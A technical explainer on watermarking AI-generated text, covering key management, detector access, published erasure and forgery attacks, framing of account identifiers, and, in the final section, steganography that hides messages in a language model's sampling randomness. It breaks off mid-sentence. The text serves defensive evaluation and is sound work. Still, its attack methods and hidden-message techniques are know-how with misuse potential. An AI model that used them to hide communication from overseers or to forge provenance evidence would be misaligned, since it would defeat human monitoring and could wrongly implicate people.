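Checking a text against several keys raises the false positive rate, a problem that *MarkTune* (2025) can make seem smaller than it is. The paper considers a provider that releases several copies of a model, each with a watermark placed in its parameters using a different key. Detection with each of ten wrong keys flagged text at about the intended 1% rate. The paper calls false positives between keys negligible, which is fair if each detector uses only its own key. But a service that tried all ten keys and reported any match would flag almost 10% of texts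 that carried none of those watermarks.

Computing time matters much less when there are few keys. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes a service that checks program code against the key of every registered provider. Checking each key takes about 40 milliseconds, so 25 keys take about one second. A million keys would take about 11 hours for a single text on the same machine.

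Knowing when and where a text appeared can reduce the number of keys to test. If a newspaper published the text in March, the detector can skip any key that the provider introduced in April. The investigator should choose the keys before looking at the scores, since choosing them afterwards would hide the extra tests.

### The privacy cost of account identifiers

A provider could give each customer a different key, or use one key and encode an account number in the text. Distinguishing a million accounts takes 20 bits. A simple design might use a separate group of tokens for each bit, which leaves only a twentieth of the evidence for each. The text would then need to be much longer than if the watermark only had to show that a particular company's model wrote it.

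Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI advertises a watermark that identifies users. Anthropic says nothing in its watermark or key could reveal the user, their organisation or their chats. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector doesn't identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations. This promise is narrower because it covers only what the detector reports, not everything the watermark could contain. EU law doesn't require identifiers either. Puccetti (2026) notes in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, that encoding longer messages goes beyond what Article 50 requires.

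The privacy risk is high because the identifier stays in the text when someone copies it. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to rewrite an anonymous complaint. If the employer could get the account number through a detector or a court order, the provider's records would identify the employee. Even if the identifier were a random number instead of a name, anyone who could read it could link the complaint to a signed letter written from the same account.

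The provider would also need to keep records for as long as it wanted to identify the source of old text. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) lists "mappings between identities and historical keys" as a requirement of private-key systems. A thief who stole those records along with the keys could identify the writers of text already public.

Errors also do more harm when a watermark identifies an account. An ordinary false positive suggests that a person used a certain company's model, but a false match to an account wrongly implicates a specific customer. Someone who obtained that customer's key could forge such a match. A provider that only needs to mark text as artificial should therefore leave account identifiers out of the watermark.

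### Rotating keys while keeping old text checkable

To rotate a key, the provider marks new text with a new key but keeps the old one for detection. Rotation limits how much text is marked with any one key, so a stolen key affects less text. An outsider also has less text from which to work out the tokens a key favours, a step towards forging the watermark.

The drawback of rotating keys is that old keys accumulate. A provider that rotates monthly has 60 keys after five years. If each test has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, testing a text of unknown age against all 60 keys gives a combined rate of about 0.6%. With yearly rotation, the provider has five keys and a combined rate of 0.05%.

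Deleting old keys would leave fewer to manage, but text marked with them could no longer be checked. The European Commission's Code allows a signatory to retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and still recognises text marked earlier. A company that closes its detector without a replacement must make it available to the authorities in confidence, so that they can check old text. A provider should therefore plan to keep every detection key indefinitely, including after a sale or closure.

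The key alone isn't enough. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* recommends that providers record the following for each version of a watermark:

- a configuration identifier
- the detector and key versions
- the dates when the version was valid
- the model and tokenizer versions it supports
- calibration data and the key-management policy

The tokenizer divides text into tokens. If a new version treats "overcast" as one token where the old version used "over" and "cast", the detector will compute different windows and may miss a watermark. The provider therefore has to keep the old tokenizer along with the old key.

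The validity dates of successive keys should overlap because a large service doesn't update every server at once. If a key change takes two days, text from those days could carry either key's watermark. The detector should test for both keys and count this as two tests.

No provider has published a key rotation schedule that others could copy, and researchers haven't established an ideal interval. Rotating the key with each major model release is a reasonable starting point, because the provider has to recalibrate the detector then anyway. Monthly rotation is worth the extra false positives only if the provider has good reason to fear a leak or can usually date the text it tests.

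### What a leak does to past evidence

Someone with a leaked key can write text that the detector flags as watermarked, or find the words that contribute most to a genuine watermark and change them. The false-positive rate for ordinary unmarked text stays the same, because most writers don't have the key. But that rate doesn't account for forgery, so even a p-value of one in a billion no longer shows that the provider's model wrote the text.

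Rotating the watermark key doesn't prevent backdated forgeries. A forger can use a leaked key from 2026 to write a document in 2028 and date it 2026, and a detector that still accepts the old key will find the watermark.

A watermark can still be good evidence after the key leaks if someone can prove that the text existed before the leak. Suppose an intruder steals a key on 10 April. A marked article that an independent archive saved in February is still good evidence, because nobody outside the provider had the key then. The same article would be much weaker evidence if it first appeared in May. If the provider discovers the theft in June and can't establish when it happened, even evidence from March is open to doubt.

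The European Commission's Code could help because it requires signatories to let users download a digitally signed detection result. The result includes the time and a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. A signed result from February would show that this exact text already carried the mark then. The provider should keep the signing key on a separate system from the watermark key, because an intruder who stole both could forge a text and a backdated result to support it.

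Logs of the model's output could provide further evidence, but the Code requires signatories to limit how long they keep such logs. The logs may be deleted before a dispute begins, so signed results are a better way to preserve evidence about important texts.

After a leak, the provider should mark new text with a new key and publish the dates when the old key was in use. The detector for the old key should remain available, but its results need a warning that someone else could have produced the mark. Without that warning, schools or courts might continue to treat a forged mark as strong evidence.

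### Why unlimited queries help an attacker

An attacker who can use the detector doesn't need the key to check whether they have erased a watermark. They can edit the text a little at a time and run the detector after each change, stopping once it no longer finds the watermark. This helps them avoid damaging the text more than necessary.

Repeated queries also help someone who wants a false match. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker who submits 100 unrelated unmarked texts should expect one false match. At 0.01%, the attacker needs about 10,000 texts, which would take 100 days at a limit of 100 checks a day. A strict threshold and a query limit are therefore more effective together.

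How much the detector reveals in each reply matters even more. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different detectors help an attacker. The researchers generated 1,000 watermarked answers, averaging 360 tokens, and used human-written answers to test forgery. The detector had a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the attackers' success rates against Aaronson's rule with one key.

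| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answer | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Erasure by changing 10% of tokens | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of tokens | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

A yes-or-no answer from the detector made attackers somewhat more successful at removing the watermark by rephrasing, and they damaged the text less. But their forgeries succeeded only about as often as they would by chance. Scores for individual tokens made both attacks far more effective. Milis and colleagues found that the p-value of a whole text is almost as useful to attackers, because they can estimate the effect of a change by comparing the p-values before and after it.

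Security therefore conflicts with clear reporting. Someone who needs to interpret a result fairly should see the p-value and the number of tokens scored. A provider can give those details to verified experts, but a service that anyone can query repeatedly should return only a verdict.

### Choosing who can use the detector

The European Commission's Code generally requires signatories to give the public access to a detector when the public may see the content. It makes a temporary exception for watermarks in plain text, because their detectors are less reliable and could mislead people. Signatories may limit those detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's access rules follow this approach.

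| Access | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private detector | Gives attackers no feedback | Outsiders depend on the provider to check a text |
| Rate-limited service | Lets people check text while the key stays secret | An attacker can spread queries across many accounts |
| Public software | Works without sending text to the provider | Exposes the key and allows unlimited checks |

The Code encourages rate limits as protection against attacks, but it also requires free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests" for regulators, media, researchers and several other groups. An attacker who took over a newsroom's account could therefore send unlimited queries. For these accounts, the provider has to rely on strong login security and monitoring for unusual activity.

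Privacy rules make that activity harder to recognise. A long series of slightly different versions of the same text would be a clear sign of an attack, but signatories must delete each submitted text as soon as the check ends. They may keep minimal traffic logs for security, so a provider can still look for sudden increases in an account's use.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector for a text. The options include a standard way to query different detectors and a shared service run by several companies. Puccetti proposes a central verifier that checks for signed metadata and, if it finds none, sends the text to every participating provider. This helps someone who doesn't know which model to suspect, but it brings back the multiple-key problem. If 20 providers each have a false-positive rate of 1%, together they will flag about 18% of unmarked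 texts, so a shared verifier needs a much stricter threshold for each provider. It also exposes confidential texts to more companies.

### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise based on TextSeal, whose sampler switches at random between two keys. The public detector uses only the first key, while the provider keeps the second secret and uses both to settle disputes. The two keys should give similar scores on untampered text. An attacker guided by the public detector mostly changes the public score, so the provider can test for a gap between the two.

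For example, a 200-token text written by a person should score about 200 under each key. Suppose a forger raises the public score to 280 while the private score stays at 200. The difference between the scores normally has a standard deviation of 20, so a gap of 80 is four standard deviations. The combined score is also four standard deviations above its expected value, so the provider would find a watermark but also see signs of forgery. To calculate the probability of such a gap more exactly, Milis and colleagues randomly swap the two keys' scores at each position many times and count how often the gap is at least as large.

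The design makes the mark harder to detect. Because the public detector has half the evidence per token, it needs about four times as much text as a detector for a one-key watermark. The provider's combined test needs about twice as much.

It also offers less protection against an attacker who knows about the imbalance test. In experiments, an attacker who could see every token's public score and kept the imbalance small forged up to 45% of texts without either private test detecting the forgery. The best adaptive rephrasing removed the watermark from 99% of texts, compared with 81% for ordinary rephrasing without a detector. Milis and colleagues call the added risk "real but bounded". That description is reasonable for a detector that gives only a verdict, where removal stayed close to what was possible without a detector. But it understates the danger of publishing the first key as software,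 which would let users calculate every token's score.

Cryptographers have tried to solve the problem by placing a digital signature in the text, so that anyone could check it with a public key but only the provider could create it. According to Milis and colleagues, existing designs either fail when too little of the text survives unchanged or are impractical for predictable text. Puccetti finds a similar trade-off across marking methods, since none both survives editing and resists forgery.

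For now, the safest form of public access is a hosted service that requires a login, limits the number of checks and returns only a verdict. The provider can offer detailed results to verified experts and use a private key for serious disputes.

### What outsiders can learn without the key or detector

Keeping the detector private doesn't hide the watermark completely. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues showed that ordinary users can test whether a model has a watermark by sending it carefully chosen prompts. They developed a statistical test for each of three families of watermarks. A green-list watermark, for example, changes the model's preference between suitable words when the preceding words change. A watermark that uses a stored sequence of random numbers reduces the variety of answers to a repeated prompt.

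The tests needed only a limited number of queries and in some cases also revealed settings such as the strength of the bias. When the researchers tried them on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, they found no strong evidence of a watermark. Those results don't apply to watermarks providers have introduced since.

Detecting a watermark this way doesn't reveal the key, and the watermark's existence is already public if the provider has announced it. An auditor could use such tests to check whether a provider is marking text as promised. But a negative result would be inconclusive, because each test is designed to detect the traces of a particular family of watermarks, and newer designs may leave different traces.

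Undetectable watermarks are supposed to make these tests impossible. Many rely on pseudorandom codes, which should look random to anyone without the key. In December 2025, *Cryptanalysis of Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* presented three attacks on these codes. Two could distinguish the codes from random strings, and the third interfered with decoding. The attacks weakened the claimed security at every setting the researchers examined, and at least one took little computing power.

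The result doesn't rule out an undetectable watermark. The original proof shows that attacks become impractical as the codes get longer, but not that the codes used in practice are long enough. Some randomly generated keys were also weak. The researchers proposed safer settings and a new way to generate keys that avoids the weak ones. Even so, the limited length of a language model's output kept the codes below 128-bit security, the usual standard for modern cryptography. A provider shouldn't promise that a watermark based on these codes is undetectable unless it has tested its own code length and key generator against the published attacks.

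## Testing a watermark against erasure and forgery

An attacker who has neither the key nor the detector can still erase a watermark by rewording the text, or forge one after studying enough watermarked text. Erasure lets machine-written text pass as human. Forgery can do more harm, because it turns the watermark into false evidence against a provider or a person. Design choices that protect a watermark against one attack tend to expose it to the other.

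### Why resisting one attack invites the other

In a watermark that uses a window, a token counts as evidence after an edit only if the token and its entire window survive. If an editor replaces 20% of the tokens at random, a green list that never changes keeps 80% of its evidence. With a one-token window, 64% survives (0.8²), and with a four-token window only 33% does (0.8⁵). The random variation in the score stays the same, so detection with the four-token window takes about nine times as much text as it would without the edits. Real edits often fall close together and damage fewer windows than random ones. Even so, Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's textGrain dropped to 17% after 25% of the words changed.

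A long window also makes the pattern harder to learn. If the green list never changes, an attacker can identify its words by comparing word frequencies in watermarked and ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a one-token window produces 50,000 lists, but words such as "the" occur often enough for an attacker to learn the lists they produce. A four-token window produces about 6 billion billion lists, and most windows appear only once in any collection the attacker could gather.

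In 2024, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev turned this kind of learning into a practical attack. According to Carmona and colleagues, they learned enough about the green lists from watermarked text alone to both forge and erase the watermark.

### A comparison of nine watermarks

Carmona and colleagues tested erasure and forgery attacks on eight existing watermarks and their new one, KeyedLex. The attacker knows how the watermark works and has watermarked text, ordinary text and a language model, but can't use the detector.

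To measure forgery, the researchers used up to three methods to learn the pattern from 200 to 12,000 watermarked texts. They forged 600 texts of 200 tokens each and counted how many the detector accepted at a false-positive rate of 5%. To measure erasure, they edited 200 watermarked and 200 ordinary texts in the same way and calculated how much of its ability to tell them apart the detector lost. The table gives the most successful attack of each type on seven of the watermarks. The first figure in each pair is for the model OPT-1.3B and the second for Mistral-7B.

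| Watermark | What determines the pattern | Forgeries accepted | Detector's advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Previous few tokens | 6%, 9% | 66%, 68% |
| Green list with a longer window | Previous few tokens | 5%, 7% | 93%, 80% |
| Green list with a one-token window | Previous token | 94%, 90% | 37%, 41% |
| Fixed green list | Nothing in the text | 100%, 100% | 15%, 18% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 87%, 94% | 25%, 22% |
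| SemStamp | Meaning of the sentence | 96%, 97% | 100%, not tested |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33%, 56% | 53%, 60% |

The 6% for SynthID-Text is no evidence of forgery. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector should accept about 30 of 600 unrelated texts by chance, and the 36 it accepted are within the normal range.

The erasure figures are harder to interpret. They are based on the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an ordinary one, which is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. SynthID-Text fell from almost 100% to about 67%, losing about 66% of its advantage over guessing. That 66% is not the share of texts that escaped detection. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at 67% would find only about 4% of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The fixed green list kept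 85% of its advantage, but its detector would find only about 39% by the same calculation. A watermark that survives rewording in this table may still go undetected in most texts at the strict threshold a provider would use.

SIR and SemStamp tie the watermark's pattern to the text's meaning, which a paraphrase should preserve. This made SIR's watermark harder to erase, but attackers could learn its pattern too. SemStamp divides possible meanings into a few regions, which were easy to learn. Its watermark disappeared completely once the attacker removed the punctuation that separates sentences.

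KeyedLex sorts sentences into four groups by their grammar. Each group has its own green list, which applies to the next sentence. The detector tries all four lists on every sentence, so it can recognise the mark even if an edit has changed the previous sentence. Carmona and colleagues judge each watermark by the worse of its two results, and KeyedLex does best by that measure on both models.

That ranking compares two different quantities, the share of forgeries accepted and the share of detection ability lost. A provider that mainly fears false accusations should prefer SynthID-Text to KeyedLex, because forgeries of SynthID-Text succeeded no more often than chance on OPT-1.3B, while a third of KeyedLex forgeries succeeded. KeyedLex was also harder to detect in unedited text, with a detection rate of 87.5% against 100% for SynthID-Text at a 1% false-positive rate. KeyedLex's resistance to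 forgery may partly reflect a weak attack, since only 56% of the forger's texts passed even when the researchers gave it the secret lists.

Both models are small, and all the texts were in English. The tests used the public release of SynthID-Text, not the watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI run. The results support the trade-off between the two attacks, but they don't give an erasure rate for Claude or ChatGPT.

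### Why published results for SynthID-Text disagree

Other researchers have reported far lower erasure rates and far higher forgery rates for the same watermark. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) erased it from at most 14% of texts. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) forged it in most attempts on one set of prompts.

| Test | Attack | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
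| Carmona and colleagues | Erasure | Lost advantage over guessing | 66–68% |
| Ng and colleagues | Erasure | Average score below 0.5 | At most 14% |
| Li and colleagues | Erasure | Text no longer detected, with a target false-positive rate of 1% | 69–100%, depending on the attack and model |
| Carmona and colleagues | Forgery | Text accepted at a false-positive rate of 5% | 6–9% |
| An and colleagues | Forgery | Text accepted at a nominal false-positive rate of 1% | 84–89% on short instructions, 6–13% on book reports |

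Ng and colleagues' low figure comes from how they defined success. They generated answers to 100 prompts and edited them in nine ways, including synonym replacement, translation into another language and back, and paraphrasing. They counted a watermark as erased only if the average score fell below 0.5. But text without a watermark averaged 0.501, with a median of 0.500, so about half of unmarked texts would not have counted as erased.

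Synonym replacement lowered the average score from 0.563 to 0.510, and the researchers counted 11% of these attempts to erase the watermark as successful. The spread of the unmarked scores suggests that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would need a threshold of about 0.522. With that threshold, the watermark would count as erased in roughly 90% of the texts with replaced synonyms, compared with 11% under the researchers' threshold.

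The 14% figure is for a neural paraphrasing model, and it may be weak evidence about erasure. Scores after that paraphrase varied about four times as much as those of unmarked text, which would happen if the rewritten texts were much shorter. Some short texts score below 0.5 by chance.

Ng and colleagues also tested a watermark based on a publicly checkable digital signature, and every type of edit destroyed it in every text.

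### Why forgery depends on the text and the attacker's access

An and colleagues trained small Llama models on 10,000 watermarked texts, so that the models picked up traces of the watermark, and then amplified those traces. Carmona and colleagues trained a model on the same number of watermarked texts without amplification, and the detector accepted only 5% to 9% of its SynthID-Text forgeries. In An and colleagues' comparison, training alone achieved 38% to 43% on short instructions, so amplification explains part of the difference between the two studies' results.

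The type of text mattered even more. On book reports, the detector accepted only 13% and 6% of the full method's forgeries. It accepted about as much text from ordinary models with no watermark, 9% and 7%, so the attack had essentially failed. The threshold was supposed to let through only 1% of unmarked text, so the real false-positive rate was much higher than stated. On short instructions, the detector accepted 6% of unmarked texts from one model and 15% from the other. The forgeries with acceptance rates of 84% and above still did far better than this.

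Repetition may also have raised the forgery rate. One of the paper's sample forgeries, an answer about beach holidays, has five sentences in a row that begin "The best time to visit". The paper describes no correction for such repeats. An and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign that the forged text reads well, but repetitive text also has low perplexity.

Forging a watermark is easier for an attacker who can query the model than for one who has only a fixed collection of text. In *MarkSec*, Li and colleagues tested forgery of green lists with one-token and three-token windows. A method that sends chosen prompts to the watermarked model and reads its token probabilities got 98% to 100% of forgeries accepted at both window lengths. The longer window gave no protection against this method because the attacker did not have to wait for a window to recur by chance. This was a small feasibility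 test with 100 texts per setting, and the same method failed completely to erase marks with three-token windows. Still, a provider that returns token probabilities should include this kind of attacker in its tests.

The measured success rate of Jovanović and colleagues' attack varies widely with the set-up, so none of the following figures applies generally. In Carmona and colleagues' tests against green lists with a one-token window, the attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time after learning from at least 5,000 texts, with the detector's false-positive rate at 5%. An and colleagues measured 10% to 42% against a green list at their nominal 1% threshold. In the *MarkSec* test, the detector accepted at most 1% of the attack's forgeries.

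### How quality requirements change the ranking

An attacker could erase any watermark by replacing the text with nonsense, so an erasure rate means little unless the text is still usable afterwards. Li and colleagues measured erasure and usability together in 26,096 outputs from tests of six watermarks on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a text as a usable success only if the detector found the watermark before the attack but not after it, and Prometheus, a language model that grades text, scored the attacked text at least 3.

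The table shows the averages across the three models for SynthID-Text on news-style writing.

| Type of attack | Erased, among texts first detected | Erased and of acceptable quality, among all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Editing individual tokens, guided by the model's probabilities | 95% | 29% |
| Full rewrite by a general language model | 89% | 82% |
| Rewriting only the most suspicious passages | 86% | 57% |
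| Repeated rewriting with quality checks | 85% | 44% |
| Rewriting with a specialised paraphrasing model | 78% | 65% |

Editing individual tokens erased the most watermarks but performed worst when text quality was also counted. The full rewrite was the most effective at producing usable text. It requires no knowledge of the watermark, so keeping the design secret would not prevent it.

The full rewrite also erased 84% of the marks from a fixed green list, nearly as many as from SynthID-Text. The fixed list had looked far more durable in Carmona and colleagues' comparison. The strict threshold probably explains much of the difference, because a watermark can keep most of its average advantage and still score too low to be detected. An operator who accepts easy forgery in return for robustness may therefore gain less than expected from the AUROC figures, which measure that average advantage.

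Learning the watermark's pattern first gave attackers little help in erasing it. Li and colleagues tested five attacks of this kind on green lists. The best of them produced more usable successes than the best general attack in two of four settings, by 13 and 3 percentage points, and slightly fewer in the other two. Forgery also succeeded less often when the text had to meet a quality requirement. In the test where the detector accepted nearly every forgery, only 47% to 64% were both accepted and good enough for the grader.

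A combined success rate can make a weak watermark look robust. On the short instructions in the Dolly collection, the detector initially found SynthID-Text in only 113 of 200 texts from two models. The full rewrite removed the watermark from 112 of those, and 104 of the results passed the quality check. The usable success rate was 52% of all 200 texts, compared with 85% on news-style text from the same models. The Dolly rate is lower because it counts as failures the 87 texts in which the detector found no watermark before the rewrite.

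The quality scores are also limited, because no independent human raters checked them and a faithful rewrite of a poor answer may still score poorly. Li and colleagues did screen the outputs for obvious failures, such as empty or badly repetitive text. This removed only 20 usable successes from the whole study, and the full rewrite still ranked first.

### Forging an account identifier

*Pin It on Anyone* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) showed that an attacker without the key can forge the account identifiers that some watermarks carry. The attacker controls a few accounts with known identifiers and can compare each account's token probabilities with those of the unwatermarked model. The attacker then rewrites a text so that the provider's decoder reads another customer's identifier.

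They tested this with the MPAC watermark on 800 texts from four open-weight models. With eight colluding accounts, the decoder returned the chosen 8-bit identifier every time. With twelve accounts and 16-bit identifiers, it did so for 96% to 99% of texts. An ordinary paraphrase changed the identifier only at random.

The number of accounts limits whom the attacker can frame. Without the key, the attacker can only work out which parts of the text encode which bits of the identifier by comparing accounts. An attacker with one account can reliably forge only one other identifier, the one with every bit flipped. If the target's identifier differs from the attacker's in 8 of 16 bits, there are 12,870 possible sets of 8, and the attacker's observations don't favour any of them. Batorski and colleagues prove that no attack can then succeed more than once in 12,870 attempts on average. Additional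 accounts remove this ambiguity.

Four other watermarks differed in how many accounts they could withstand. CycleShift generally failed against a single account, while RSBH withstood all but large groups. Longer identifiers made forgery less reliable in 200-token texts, but also made the genuine identifier harder to read. None of the five watermarks could carry 64 bits in a text of that length.

The attacker can also estimate in advance the probability that a forgery will work. Whenever the estimate was 100%, the decoder returned the intended identifier. Restricting access to the decoder would therefore not stop an attacker from selecting the successful forgeries.

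The rewritten texts kept the topic but lost some of the content. Two language models compared them with the originals and scored them on a scale from 1 to 5. The rewritten texts averaged 2.3 to 3.2, and ordinary paraphrases averaged 3.1 to 3.6. The lost content may matter little to someone who only wants a harmful text to carry another person's identifier.

Batorski and colleagues simulated all the accounts and didn't attack a deployed service. Their attacker needs the unwatermarked model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but getting a closed one would normally require an insider at the company. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could see the full list of token probabilities, whereas commercial services return only the highest ones or none. A provider can make the attack harder by withholding probabilities, keeping identifiers secret from the account holders, or using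 a different encoding for each account. But the researchers didn't measure how many queries the attack would need without the probabilities, so a decoded identifier isn't safe to treat as proof even with these defenses.

### Whether any watermark can resist erasure

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) presents a theoretical argument that no watermark can withstand every attempt at erasure. The attacker needs a way to make random changes to a text and a way to judge whether the result is still good enough. They make a change, keep it if the quality holds up, and repeat. Eventually the text is still an acceptable answer to the prompt but no longer depends on the watermarked text they started with.

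A detector with a low false-positive rate must leave most acceptable answers unflagged. Suppose a prompt has a million acceptable answers and the detector flags 10,000 of them, or 1%. The attacker starts with one of those 10,000, generated by the watermarked model. If the attacker's changes eventually make all million answers equally likely, the detector will flag the final text only 1% of the time. A stricter detector flags fewer answers, which makes the attack more likely to succeed.

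The argument applies to any pattern, including one tied to meaning, and the attacker needs neither the key nor the detector. But it depends on several assumptions, which *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates formally:

- The random changes preserve quality with a known minimum probability.
- The attacker can judge quality correctly.
- A series of acceptable changes can lead from any acceptable answer to any other, at every quality level the attacker might want.
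- The changes don't move the text through a fixed cycle.

These conditions may not hold for every kind of text. In a sonnet, changing one rhyming word spoils the poem unless another word changes with it, so a series of small acceptable changes might never lead from one good version to another. The attack is also impractical if the text takes millions of changes to lose the influence of its starting point, although the theorem still applies. Insisting on high quality lowers the attacker's chance of success too. In an example from *Sandcastles in the Storm*, an attacker who aims for median quality has roughly half the maximum chance.

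In practice, attackers have simpler options. In Li and colleagues' SynthID-Text tests, repeated rewriting with quality checks, which resembles the theorem's random walk, produced about half as many usable successes as a single full rewrite. The theorem matters more for what a provider can promise than for describing the most likely attack.

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson accepts that people can remove current watermarks with a little extra work, for example by translating the text or paraphrasing it with an open model. He expects watermarks based on meaning to be much harder to remove, but says the impossibility result suggests that none will be foolproof. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, but replacing every word will. It adds that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated, which is reasonable if a person rewrote it but not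 if another model did.

The main reply to the impossibility argument is that a removable watermark can still identify text from people who don't try to remove it. Suppose 1,000 people submit watermarked text and 100 of them erase the mark. A detector that finds 90% of the other 900 texts will identify 810. Such a detector is useful for estimating how much machine-written text a website receives, but much less useful for catching an organised disinformation campaign, which has a strong reason to erase the mark.

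The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that few people will make the effort to erase a watermark. He points to Pangram, a detector that looks for an AI writing style. Anyone could keep revising a text until Pangram classed it as human, but he observes that almost nobody does and that people get caught. But people who revised their text successfully would not be among those caught, which weakens his evidence. Erasure would also become more common if someone built it into a popular writing tool. Mowshowitz also worries that a person who removes a watermark could cite the negative test result as a defence.

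### What a fair robustness test must report

Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark around text quality, the number of tokens needed for detection, and resistance to tampering. They concluded that existing watermarks were good enough to deploy. Later results show that a test also has to specify the attacker's access and the exact definition of success. A report should include:

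- the watermark version and settings, the model, and the type, language and length of the texts
- the detection rate before the attack
- the false-positive rate measured on unmarked text, as well as the intended rate
- the share of texts detected after the attack at that same threshold
- the share of attacks that both succeeded and preserved quality and meaning
- the attacker's knowledge of the design, number of watermarked texts and queries, and access to token probabilities or the detector
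- the number of texts tested and the margin of error

The tester should apply each edit to unmarked text too, as Carmona and colleagues did, because editing can change the scores of both marked and unmarked text. The length of the edited text also matters, since a summary may escape detection just by being too short to contain enough evidence of the watermark.

A forgery test needs a comparison with an attacker who hasn't learned the watermark's pattern. Carmona and colleagues made this comparison by having the same attacker favour a random list of words. Against the fixed green list on OPT-1.3B, 43% of those texts passed, although the nominal false-positive rate was 5%. The real attack's forgeries passed 97% of the time, and without the comparison, all of that success would have seemed to come from what the attacker had learned.

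Automatic quality scores are practical for thousands of texts, but people should check a sample for errors in meaning. A fluent rewrite of a medical answer could score high even if the dose is wrong. The people checking shouldn't know which texts came from an attack.

Small tests leave considerable uncertainty. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can make thousands of attempts would succeed many times. A provider should repeat the test after changing the model, the sampler or the detector. The test should include at least one attack adapted to the watermark's design and a full rewrite by a current language model.

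## How hidden messages can be carried by the draw

A watermark lets its key holder infer that a certain model probably produced a text. Someone who controls the random numbers can make the text carry much more information, such as a password or part of a stolen file, while everyone else sees an ordinary answer. Hiding a message this way is called steganography. It keeps observers from noticing that two people are exchanging secrets, whereas encryption hides only the content of their messages.

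### The prisoners' problem

Modern research on hidden messages began with a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983 and published in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every letter and will put them both in solitary confinement if anything looks like a code. They have to hide the plan in letters that the warden would expect them to write.

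The problem came from arms control, where equipment in one country would send measurements to another to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The receiving country needed to know that nobody had altered the data, and the host country needed to know that the transmissions contained nothing else. The host could therefore decrypt and check each one. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons explained how the sender could still cheat. Suppose each message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host sees the expected measurements either way, but a receiver who can tell the forms apart learns one extra bit from the sender's choice. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

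Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, left far more room for hidden messages. In two schemes of the time, the sender needed a random number to sign, so every message had an enormous number of valid signatures. Simmons showed that the sender could replace the random number with a hidden message and still produce a valid signature. The hidden message could be as long as the open one. But the receiver needed the sender's secret signing key to read it, and could use that key to forge the sender's signature.

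### Algorithm-substitution attacks

An attacker can use the same weakness against people who never agreed to send anything. In an algorithm-substitution attack, someone replaces a program with a version that appears to work normally but leaks secrets through its random choices. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway studied this threat to encryption software in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (2014). Many encryption methods attach a random value to each message, which altered software can replace with an encrypted copy of the user's key. The recipient can still decrypt the message, and even a test that uses the user's key can't distinguish the encrypted copy from a random value.

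Bellare and colleagues call this "the danger of choice". A standard can require software to choose a value at random, but no one can tell from the output whether it did. They proved that encryption can resist the attack if each message has only one valid encrypted form at a given point in the conversation, because the recipient's software would then reject any other form. Information can still leak in other ways, such as through the timing of messages. Colombo and Vizár (2025) proved that no encryption scheme is enough on its own against an attacker who both substitutes the algorithm and steals keys.

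In *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017), Berndt and Liśkiewicz proved that algorithm substitution attacks are a form of steganography. An undetectable attack on an encryption scheme exists exactly when someone can hide messages securely in that scheme's output. If the software uses 10 bits of randomness, one encrypted message can reliably leak at most 10 bits. Such an attack is therefore impossible on a deterministic algorithm. A language model's sampler leaves a lot of room for one because it makes a random choice at almost every token.

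### How encrypted data can replace random numbers

Good encryption makes any message look like a series of fair coin tosses. The simplest example is the one-time pad, in which the sender secretly tosses a coin for each bit of the message, flips the bit on heads and leaves it alone on tails. Even a message of all zeros becomes a random mixture of zeros and ones. Only someone with a record of the tosses can recover the message.

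A sampler can use these bits in place of the generator's output. In the example "The sky this morning is", "overcast" covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8. A number made from encrypted bits is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it still selects "overcast" 30% of the time. Every other word also keeps the probability the model gave it.

A receiver who knows those probabilities can work backwards from the words, as in seed recovery. Each token in the example reveals an average of 1.49 bits of the encrypted data, equal to the entropy of the draw. With enough tokens, the receiver can recover the data and decrypt it.

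Encryption alone doesn't make the scheme secure. Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meteor* that one draw may reveal only part of the data behind it. If the sender then reuses that data, the two draws are no longer independent, and an observer with the model could detect this given enough text.

### Perfect and computational undetectability

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined perfect security by comparing two probability distributions, one for ordinary texts (C) and one for texts with a hidden message (S). The measure is the relative entropy:

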